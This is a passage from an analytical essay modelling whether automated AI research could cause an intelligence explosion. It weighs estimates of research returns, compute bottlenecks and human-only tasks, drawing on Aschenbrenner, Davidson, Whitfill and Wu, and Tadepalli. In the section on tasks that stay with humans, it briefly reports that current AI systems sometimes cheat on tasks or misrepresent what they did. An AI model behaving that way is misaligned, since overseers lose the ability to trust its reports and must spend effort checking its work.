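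Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward twice. The first adjustment accounts for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and software that lets models use tools, and for ways to make models generate text faster. These gains multiply with those from better training methods, so they think including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. The second accounts for improvements that give AI new abilities, which measurements of efficiency largely miss. They think these could plausibly double r again. Their best guess after both adjustments is about 1 to 4.

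Their last adjustment instead lowers the range, to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because computing power grew throughout the period the estimates are based on.

None of the three adjustments comes from a measurement, yet together they determine whether most of the values are above 1. If only the downward adjustment is right, the published values halve to 0.4 for chess, 0.7 for vision and 0.95 for language models, and satisfiability solvers are the only field in the table still above 1. If all three are right in full, the published values double, and even chess rises to 1.7.

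The first upward adjustment has some support. Ho's best guess for the yearly gain from all improvements in training is, in log points, a little over twice the historical rate for language models, though it is very uncertain. But researchers had to produce the additional gains, and if their number grew faster than the number working on the original training methods, research effort grew faster than the estimates assume. In that case, r would rise by less than a factor of two.

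The second upward adjustment is harder to assess because there is no agreed unit for measuring new abilities. Tadepalli avoids the problem by treating the range of tasks AI can do as a separate condition for an explosion, rather than as a multiplier on r. Davidson's later work with Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, based on computer vision, and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

### Matching effort to results

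Every estimate depends on knowing whose work produced the gains. Erdil and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues had to abandon several promising cases for this reason. For example, Bloom's group had a good record of the falling price of light, but the improvement came from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things, and they couldn't construct a series that covered all of that research.

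Language models present the same difficulty. The Transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, and that idea draws heavily on computer vision research. Counting only language papers leaves out the vision researchers, but adding every vision paper would include much irrelevant work. OpenAI's staff count leaves out academic research, which Ho and Whitfill think has probably grown more slowly, so the estimate of r based on that count may be too low.

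Erdil and colleagues found that the record of progress often can't be used to choose between measures of research effort. In many cases, no measure they tried fitted the data significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect (λ = 0). Research plainly does have an effect, so the records are probably too short and too noisy to reveal it. The choice of measure therefore depends mainly on the analyst's judgement, and the published intervals don't include the uncertainty this adds.

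### The assumption of steady progress

The division at the start of this section is exact only if the pace of progress is constant. In the law of motion, the pace itself changes at the rate

λ × (growth rate of research effort) − β × (growth rate of efficiency)

If the pace of progress has been steady, r equals the ratio of the two growth rates. If progress has been speeding up, r is higher than the ratio, and if it has been slowing down, r is lower.

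With Tadepalli's growth rates and a λ of 0.5, r is 1.07 if the pace of progress was constant. It would be 1.39 if the pace had been rising by 0.1 log points (roughly 10%) a year, and 0.87 if it had been falling at the same rate. Existing measurements of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect a change in pace of that size.

Ho and Whitfill suspect that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. Laboratories also began hiring much faster after the release of ChatGPT, and the larger workforce may not yet have had its full effect on the pace of progress. Both effects would make the simple ratio an underestimate.

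### From human researchers to automated ones

The estimates describe laboratories that roughly doubled their staff each year by hiring, and they may not hold for a workforce that grows far faster through copying. Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows whether research improves the efficiency of running models as readily as the efficiency of training them. They also think r could be higher than estimated, since analysts usually treat a gain in capability as equivalent to a number of extra copies, and it could be worth more than that.

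### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the historical record will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They make several proposals, and other teams have since partly carried out some of them.

Experiments could measure how much software progress comes from better data by controlling which algorithms and training text each model uses. Patel and Han's 2026 study did this, but only with small models.

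Another approach is to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues partly did this by retraining older model designs, but again with small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a full test would require a training run at the scale of the best current models, which few organisations can afford.

They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. Such a trial would come closest to showing what extra researchers could achieve with limited hardware, but none appears to have been published as of October 2026.

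Chan and colleagues (September 2026) say that a good estimate of r requires knowing how AI companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report this information.

### Whether the evidence favours an explosion

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the empirical evidence favours explosive growth. Most of the central estimates support this claim, including those for the fields closest to modern AI. His figures imply an r of 2, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models and within their intervals for all three fields.

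The central values make the support for an r above 1 look stronger than it is. Only one interval excludes values of r below 1, and the estimate behind it drops below 1 when research effort includes OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of published papers. Computer chess, the field with the best data, gives a value below 1. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that its results were consistent with an explosion driven by software alone but were not strong evidence for one, and the later estimates don't justify much more confidence. They slightly favor an r above 1 for a period in which computing power was growing quickly.

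Because the range for r is wide, so is the range for the workforce that Aschenbrenner's claim requires. The formula from the previous section gives the starting workforce needed for five orders of magnitude of progress in a year, assuming that λ is 0.5 and that the workforce grows as its software improves. At the top of Tadepalli's interval (r = 2.52), it would have to be 8 times as large as today's. At his central value it would have to be 70 times as large, and at the bottom (r = 0.45) about 2.6 million times as large. The million-fold workforce that Aschenbrenner expects would be enough across most of this range if progress depended only on researchers. A hundredfold workforce would be enough only if r is at least 1, and the historical data don't settle whether it is.

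## Limited computing power for experiments

Most estimates of r attribute progress to researchers alone and leave out the chips they use. AI research is largely experimental. Researchers propose a change to a training method, train models with and without it, and compare the results. Automation would multiply the researchers who propose changes but not the computing power needed to test them, called experiment compute. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls this shortage of compute probably the most important bottleneck and says that millions of automated researchers might be left waiting for their experiments to finish.

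To progress ten times as fast on the same chips, automated researchers would have to make ten times as much progress per hour of computing. Aschenbrenner expects them to do this by running smaller experiments, wasting fewer of them and learning more from each.

### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers already save computing power by testing ideas in small training runs and using scaling laws to predict how those ideas will perform in large ones. Google's researchers needed only eight chips and a few days to train the original Transformer. Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years before automation. A laboratory could then use its training cluster to run 100,000 experiments at the scale of GPT-4 in a year, or tens of millions at the scale of GPT-3. If its automated researchers were equivalent to 100 million humans, every thousand of them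 would share one GPT-4-scale experiment a year and have a great deal of time to plan it.

Past discoveries give mixed evidence on whether small runs are enough to identify improvements. In small runs by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was already about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, so a small test could show that it was better, but not how large its advantage would become. Chinchilla's division of training compute between model size and data is less encouraging, because its advantage appears only in large runs.

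Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (May 2025) describes research by his team at the University of Chicago that also favours the sceptics. The team found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to find and validate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, summarises the work of Gundlach and colleagues as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or 0.18 and 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It also reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is 0.41 OOMs a year. The GPT-2 figure suggests that researchers can still find large gains on models that take little compute to train. Neither finding is a direct test of whether a method that works best in a small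 training run will also work best in a large one.

A laboratory could also choose research that needs less computing power. Aschenbrenner says that much of the present spending goes on large runs that confirm marginal gains before a company trains its next main model, and that a laboratory making very fast progress could skip these and look only for big improvements. Unhobbling often needs no large training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly predicts that AI will help most where results take little computing power to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. This would favour fast early progress, but some of the improvements that are easy to test have low limits. If the code that runs a model already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance, better code can at most double it.

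Careful preparation would save more computing power. Aschenbrenner imagines a thousand automated researchers spending the equivalent of a month checking an experiment before it starts. He asked colleagues at AI laboratories, who agreed that avoiding trivial bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the most informative ones should cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10. A tenfold saving would speed up progress tenfold if progress were proportional to the number of useful experiments, but only about threefold if additional experiments had diminishing value and progress rose with the square root of their number. The range is an informal guess, and a laboratory can make this saving only once.

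Better intuition could make some experiments unnecessary. An intern at a leading laboratory told Aschenbrenner that a senior researcher kept rejecting his proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. Automated researchers could study every experiment the laboratory had ever run, and developers could train them to predict the results of millions more. They might learn to tell from the first 1% of a large run whether it would succeed, which would save almost all the computing power that failed runs would otherwise use. But this training requires results from completed experiments, and laboratories have the fewest results from large runs, where good predictions would save the most computing power.

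Finally, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Each tenfold gain in training efficiency allows ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. Aschenbrenner adds that the cost of running a model with a given score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell nearly 1,000-fold in two years. Similar gains would allow many more experiments in reinforcement learning, where a model must generate many attempts. However, this advantage disappears if researchers need to test ideas on models close to the best available, because better algorithms also make those models more capable.

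He also suggests that better ways of spreading a training run across many sites would let the laboratory use its inference chips for experiments, which he thinks would provide at least ten times as much computing power. This is hard to reconcile with his workforce estimate, in which he already sets aside half of all the chips for experiments. With that division, the laboratory could at most double its experiment compute, and only by switching off all its automated researchers.

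### The comparison with academic researchers

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling version of the compute objection. Universities employ at least tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers. The leading laboratories have perhaps a thousand people working on algorithms, yet they account for most progress at the frontier. If extra research effort were so valuable, the academics should contribute much more. Bradbury attributes their smaller contribution to a lack of computing power.

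Situational Awareness offers several other explanations:

- Counting only researchers of similar quality, the academics probably number in the thousands, which may not be much more than the laboratories' combined staff.
- Until recently, most of them did not work on large language models.
- Those who do lack the laboratories' unpublished knowledge, so they may choose problems that don't matter or compare their methods with badly tuned alternatives.
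- They can't work at 10 or 100 times human speed, copy themselves or read every paper in the field.

These differences make the comparison much weaker evidence than it first appears. Computing power could still be part of the explanation, though, because a university group that can't afford to train large models has good reason to study something else and can't gain experience of training them. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is no more decisive. He says Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without making much faster algorithmic progress. This is a rumour about only two companies, and Google DeepMind may have used its chips badly.

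### A ceiling on the speed-up

Economists often describe how well one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity formula. Applied to AI research, and leaving aside the parallel penalty for the moment, it gives

speed-up = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its level before automation.
- α (alpha) is the weight on computing power. At α = 0.5, a small percentage increase in either input speeds up research by the same amount.
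- ρ (rho) describes how easily the inputs replace each other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, the speed-up then can't exceed

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71), even an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. For this ceiling to reach ten, ρ would have to be at least −0.30 and σ at least 0.77.

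The table shows the initial speed-up with equal weights and fixed experiment compute.

| σ | ρ | 100-fold workforce | Million-fold workforce | Unlimited workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.77 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

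At σ = 0.71, most of the benefit comes from the first hundredfold increase in the workforce, and a further 10,000-fold increase raises the speed-up by less than half, so the dispute over how many copies a laboratory could run would hardly matter. At every σ below 1, a hundredfold increase in the workforce produces less than a tenfold speed-up.

Giving computing power more weight lowers the ceiling. With α at two-thirds, the ceiling is 2.8 if ρ stays at −0.4, and a tenfold speed-up requires σ of at least 0.85. A parallel penalty also lowers the ceiling. If λ is 0.5 and applies to both inputs together, the equal-weight ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.4, and a tenfold speed-up requires σ of at least 0.87.

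The figure of −0.4 comes from manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI says complementarity that strong would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also says it knows of no good estimate for AI research, and offers manufacturing only as an example of how inputs behave elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* also rejects a sudden tenfold acceleration, mainly because of limits on experiment compute and real-world data.

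### Whether factories are a good guide

Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100. He gives several reasons to expect a value nearer zero in AI research.

The economic estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, instead of the median. Their median answer was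 a factor of six.

Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this happens because firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have in abundance. Reorganising a factory might take years, but Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

He also points out that AI research has many possible routes to improvement, some of which need few large experiments. A laboratory could shift its effort to whichever route made the best use of plentiful labour, so a shortage of computing power would stop progress only if it blocked every route.

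His argument about the ceilings is less persuasive. After discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, and he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He assumes much of what is in dispute, and partly recognises this when he says that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

The interviews that Davidson and Houlden used provide a rough check on ρ. The interviewees guessed that 900 times the labour would give a fivefold speed-up. With equal weights, the formula gives the same result when ρ is about −0.4, the manufacturing value. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the speed-up to tenfold, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range. The guesses of a few experts are therefore consistent with either value, depending on whether that adjustment is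 made.

Forethought reports Davidson's tentative estimate of a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, a scenario very close to Aschenbrenner's claim. Davidson expects limited computing power to have little effect on the early stages of an acceleration but thinks it could well stop one after a few orders of magnitude.

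### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They reasoned that a company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will buy more computing power per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it responds reveals how easily one replaces the other:

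ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research computing power, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and the company responds by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to construct most of the figures:

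- **Employees.** They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which does not separate researchers from other staff.
- **Wages.** They calculated average pay from financial statements where they could, for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. They estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- **The price of computing.** They used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.
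- **Research computing power.** They added up the estimated training computation of each company's models and divided by three. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year.

The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. On this estimate, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not cap the speed-up.

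Whitfill and Wu then considered that the useful input might be experiments close in size to the latest models, instead of computing power as such. They defined the number of these near-frontier experiments as

E = x · (research computing power / training computing power)

where x describes how well researchers extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest ones, x is 1,000. When they estimated σ with this input, they got −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them. Even the top of the 95% interval, about 0.72, is below the 0.77 that a tenfold speed-up requires with equal weights.

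The two results differ because the price of the input fell under one measure and rose under the other. Over the decade, a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. By this measure, they were substituting computing for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Since the companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, this measure implies that they couldn't easily replace such experiments with labor.

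Both results held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind's data. One important exception was adjusting the price of computing. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the true price fell even faster than rental rates did, and companies responded to it less than it seemed. With the adjusted price, σ for computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, which would make the inputs mild complements, or perhaps neither complements nor substitutes. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 caps progress at roughly 300 times the old pace, so it would not prevent a tenfold speed-up.

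Each version has a serious weakness. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it removed the apparent substitution completely. The near-frontier version depends heavily on the assumption that research computing is always a third of training computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The equation fits the data very closely, but this is weak evidence for it because training computation appears on both sides.

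Davidson also argues against treating near-frontier experiments as essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Growing research staffs may have made up the difference, but that would still be a case of labour replacing experiments.

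How much automated researchers could raise x may matter more than any of these historical estimates. A fixed x has no effect on whether progress can accelerate. If automated researchers developed the science of prediction that Aschenbrenner describes, and learned to extrapolate from runs a hundredth as large as before, they could run a hundred times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Data on human researchers can't show how far x would rise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also questions whether anyone yet knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments, because the formula depends on how much research benefits from greater intelligence and how AI systems differ from people.

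### Correcting the returns to research effort

Computing power also affects whether progress can sustain itself once AI does all the research. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case, assuming that experiment compute stays fixed and that better algorithms don't make experiments cheaper. In the notation of the law of motion, they are:

| Elasticity | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
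|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, so r must exceed 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − α) · λ > β, so r must exceed 1/(1 − α) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant staff of human researchers would already be enough to produce an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill applied the middle case, where σ is 1, to their own estimates of r. In this case, doubling labour while computing power stays fixed multiplies the combined research input by only 2^(1−α). For α, computing power's share of research spending, they again used two-thirds (their range was 59% to 75%), assuming that companies in a competitive market spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. This leaves labour with a one-third share, so r falls to a third of its former value. Their estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from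 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and all of their estimates end up below 1.

Historical estimates may be too high for this purpose because staff and computing power grew together, and counting only staff attributes to them all the progress that the extra computing power made possible. At OpenAI, for example, efficiency grew by 1.1 log points a year from 2022 to 2025, while staff grew by 0.85 and computing power by 1.3.

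| How the calculation treats computing power | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Counts its past growth | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Counts its past growth, then holds it fixed | 0.96 × 0.33 | 0.32 |

The same staff and progress figures can therefore support an estimate well above the threshold or far below it. Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 uses only the growth of laboratory staff, so it belongs with the first row. Counts of authors and papers have the same problem to the extent that they don't track computing power.

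Epoch AI gives a further reason to think that chips contributed to algorithmic progress. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Epoch AI later added that, of the software fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest growth in efficiency, each 3-fold to 4-fold a year. This is suggestive, but investment could explain much of the match, since a well-funded field can hire more people and buy more chips at the same time.

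The correction could be too severe. Spending shares may understate what researchers contribute, because a company that can't hire good people fast enough will spend the money on chips instead. The language-model estimate of r, 1.89, stays above 1 if computing's true weight is less than 47%. Eth and Davidson's adjustment for fixed hardware, which halves r, is equivalent to a weight of 50% and would lower the estimate to 0.95.

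Cheaper experiments would also help. If better algorithms reduce the cost of experiments as much as the cost of running researchers, each doubling of efficiency doubles both inputs on the same chips. The threshold is then r = 1 again, whatever the value of σ. But OpenAI's experiments would have benefited in the same way in the past, so its research input grew faster than the calculation above allows. Adding the growth in efficiency to the growth in computing power gives

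growth of research input = 0.67 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.89

r = 1.1 / 1.89 = 0.58

This is higher than 0.32 but still well short of 1.

A value below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but a large workforce could still produce a burst of progress. If σ is 1, α is two-thirds and λ is 0.5, the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 1/6. A workforce a million times larger then makes research ten times as fast, so Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up is still possible at first under Ho and Whitfill's correction. It doesn't last, because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

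If the baseline is 0.5 OOMs a year and experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, the law of motion then gives a first-year gain of about 2.0 OOMs when r before the correction is 0.96, and 3.3 OOMs when it is 1.89. These gains, which are again illustrations calculated from the formula, equal about four to seven years of progress at the old rate. A workforce 100 times the original size would start at only about twice the old pace and gain between 0.8 and 1.0 OOMs in the first year, or roughly two years' worth of progress.

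## Research tasks that stay with humans

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of that work instantly. If people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes 10 days, so research becomes ten times as fast. Adding more copies of the AI can't shorten it further, because the remaining 10 days are all human work.

If people keep a share u of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast as they did, then

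speed-up = 1 / [u + (1 − u)/s]

If people keep a share u of the research work, the speed-up can never exceed 1/u, however fast the AI is. That limit is about 3.3 if people keep 30% of the work and 2 if they keep half. If the AI works ten times as fast as people, research becomes 5.3 times as fast when people keep 10% of the work and 9.2 times as fast when they keep 1%.

Automation can also create work for people. Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so somebody has to check the results. If the tasks left to people took 10% of the original working time and checking added another 5%, the maximum speedup would fall from 10 times to 6.7 times. AI still cannot do some research tasks at all. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

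The economist William Baumol made a similar argument about whole economies. When productivity rises quickly in some sectors and hardly at all in others, the slow sectors absorb a growing share of spending and eventually hold back overall growth. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives the example that machines have taken over perhaps 80% of the work people did in 1800. Growth didn't explode, because people moved to the other 20%, which became the bottleneck.

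### Aschenbrenner's reply

Aschenbrenner thinks the economists' model is correct but matters less here, because AI only has to automate AI research. Other jobs, such as cutting hair, could stay with people long after that. An AI researcher's job is to read papers, think of ideas, test them in experiments and interpret the results, all on a computer. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the field's biggest advances, such as residual connections, were very simple.

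He does expect a long tail of difficult tasks within the job, and says the last 10% might be particularly hard to automate. His best guess is that this would delay full automation by a couple of years. Situational Awareness gives a rough timetable for this slower path:

- In 2026 or 2027, AI systems almost replace engineers but have blind spots elsewhere, and work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
- In 2027 or 2028, AI can do more than 90% of the research, and progress is at least 3 times as fast.
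- In 2028 or 2029, AI does all of it, and progress is at least 10 times as fast.

The second stage is a conservative estimate under the formula above. With 90% of the work automated, AI would only need to do its share about four times as fast as people to triple the overall pace.

Narrowing the claim to AI research excludes haircuts and laboratory work, but a slow task within AI research would still slow the research as a whole, just as a slow sector slows an economy. Aschenbrenner argues that no such task would last long, because another generation of models or further unhobbling would automate it. He also expects AI's uneven abilities to help eventually, because by the time AI matched people at its weakest task, it would be far better than them at easier ones such as coding. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress.

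### Why a crowd of students is not a Radford

Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford applies to the law of motion itself, which counts all research labour as a single quantity, R. He replaces R with a range of complementary research tasks. A thousand students can finish the easy tasks faster than one student can, but none of them can do the hardest ones.

The same applies to copies of an AI model. In Tadepalli's model, AI can therefore improve in two ways:

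- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency, so within a task the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable.

The laboratory has a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. Those chips supply automated labour, X, measured in researcher-equivalents, which grows only when efficiency improves. If u is now the share of tasks that only people can do, total research effort R can't exceed either of two limits:

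R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / u^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit is the total labour available, human and automated. The second is what the laboratory could achieve with unlimited automated labour if all its human staff moved to the tasks that AI can't do. The parameter σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At σ = 0, extra work doesn't help at all, and the second limit is the staff divided by u, which gives the same tenfold ceiling as the 100-day project. At higher values, a laboratory can compensate to some extent, perhaps by running more thorough analyses when it is short of human judgement.

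The table gives, for three values of σ, the largest research effort possible under the second limit, as a multiple of what the human staff could supply alone.

| σ | 70% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 22 | 370 | 134,000 |

Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy.

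These are multiples of effort, not of pace. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold speed-up takes a hundredfold increase in effort. To provide that increase, AI would have to be able to do at least 83% of tasks if σ is 0.61, or 99% if σ is 0. For Aschenbrenner's million-fold workforce to have its full effect, AI would have to be able to do at least 99.5% of tasks even at the higher σ. The last few tasks therefore matter much more for the full million-fold increase than for a hundredfold one.

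### Why both kinds of improvement have to be fast

Progress keeps accelerating only if R^λ in the law of motion grows faster than A^β. R can't exceed either limit, so progress must eventually slow down if one of them rises too slowly. Tadepalli proves that progress keeps accelerating if both rise fast enough, because in the long run R grows at the rate of whichever limit rises more slowly.

In a laboratory with 300 researchers and σ at 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, research effort can't exceed the equivalent of about 1,800 people, even with 100 million copies running. Improving efficiency alone would only add to a surplus of labour on the automated half. If AI can instead do 99% of the tasks, but the chips supply only 200 researcher-equivalents, research effort can't exceed the equivalent of 500 people. Improving capability alone would spread the same small automated workforce over more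 tasks.

Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) focuses on AI capability. As Tadepalli describes it, research consists of picking apples, and AI can reach only those up to a certain height. AI labour is abundant in the model, so it leaves out the limit that efficiency imposes.

Tadepalli expresses his two conditions as returns to research effort. The efficiency return is r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the human limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both must be above 1.

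### From task length to the share of work

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so no one can directly measure the share that AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to infer how fast that share is growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

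To turn a horizon into a share of work, he makes four assumptions:

1. The time a task takes a person is the only thing that determines its difficulty.
2. A model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Tasks count in proportion to their length, so a ten-hour task counts for ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. Above some length, the distribution of work follows a Pareto tail, which means that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

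Under the fourth assumption, every doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With the central estimate of k = 1.31, that fraction is 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%. If people still did 40% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 16% and a second to 6.5%.

Going from 90% to 99% automation means cutting the human share tenfold. That would take about 11 months at the recent pace of METR's trend, or about two years and four months with the lowest k in Tadepalli's range, 0.52. By this rough estimate, Aschenbrenner's guess of a couple of years' delay is reasonable if the Pareto tail holds.

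The evidence for that tail is thin. Tadepalli fitted it to METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of these 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last months, so the estimate assumes the pattern continues far beyond the data. When he included tasks that took one to four hours in the fit, k fell from 1.31 to 0.52. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

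The second assumption is doubtful too. Aschenbrenner expects AI to outperform the best engineers at coding while it still has blind spots elsewhere, and a single threshold for task length can't represent that. If some short tasks require an ability that AI lacks, extending its time horizon won't enable it to automate them.

### The estimated returns

Part of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which wouldn't continue with fixed hardware. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of it to software. In log points, horizons grew by 1.93 a year and laboratory staff by 0.86, so the central estimate is

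capability return = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

where 0.39 is 1 − σ. The efficiency return is 1.07, as before. Both central values are above 1, but efficiency only just is.

He then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence and recalculated both returns each time.

| | Central value | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
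| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the central value because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below his preferred figures than above them. Capability still looks like the easier condition. Even if tasks couldn't compensate for one another at all (σ = 0), the other central values would give a return of about 1.35. If k were also 0.52, the return would fall to about 0.53.

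In 49% of draws, both returns exceeded 1. Only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so in this model slow efficiency gains are more likely than hard-to-automate tasks to prevent an explosion.

Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the variation in whether a draw meets both conditions. Uncertainty about all the other inputs together accounts for 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

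### What the 49% leaves out

Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws that meet his conditions, and he says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on ranges and weights that he had to choose. For example, he drew σ evenly from 0 to 0.83 because those values span the evidence, although nobody has shown that they are equally likely. Other defensible ranges would give a different percentage, even if the model were exactly right. His data also come from years in which people did most of the research.

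The model also leaves out experiment compute. Its chips only run automated researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment to finish. If experiments have a two-thirds weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute they need, the efficiency return would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. That is above the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval.

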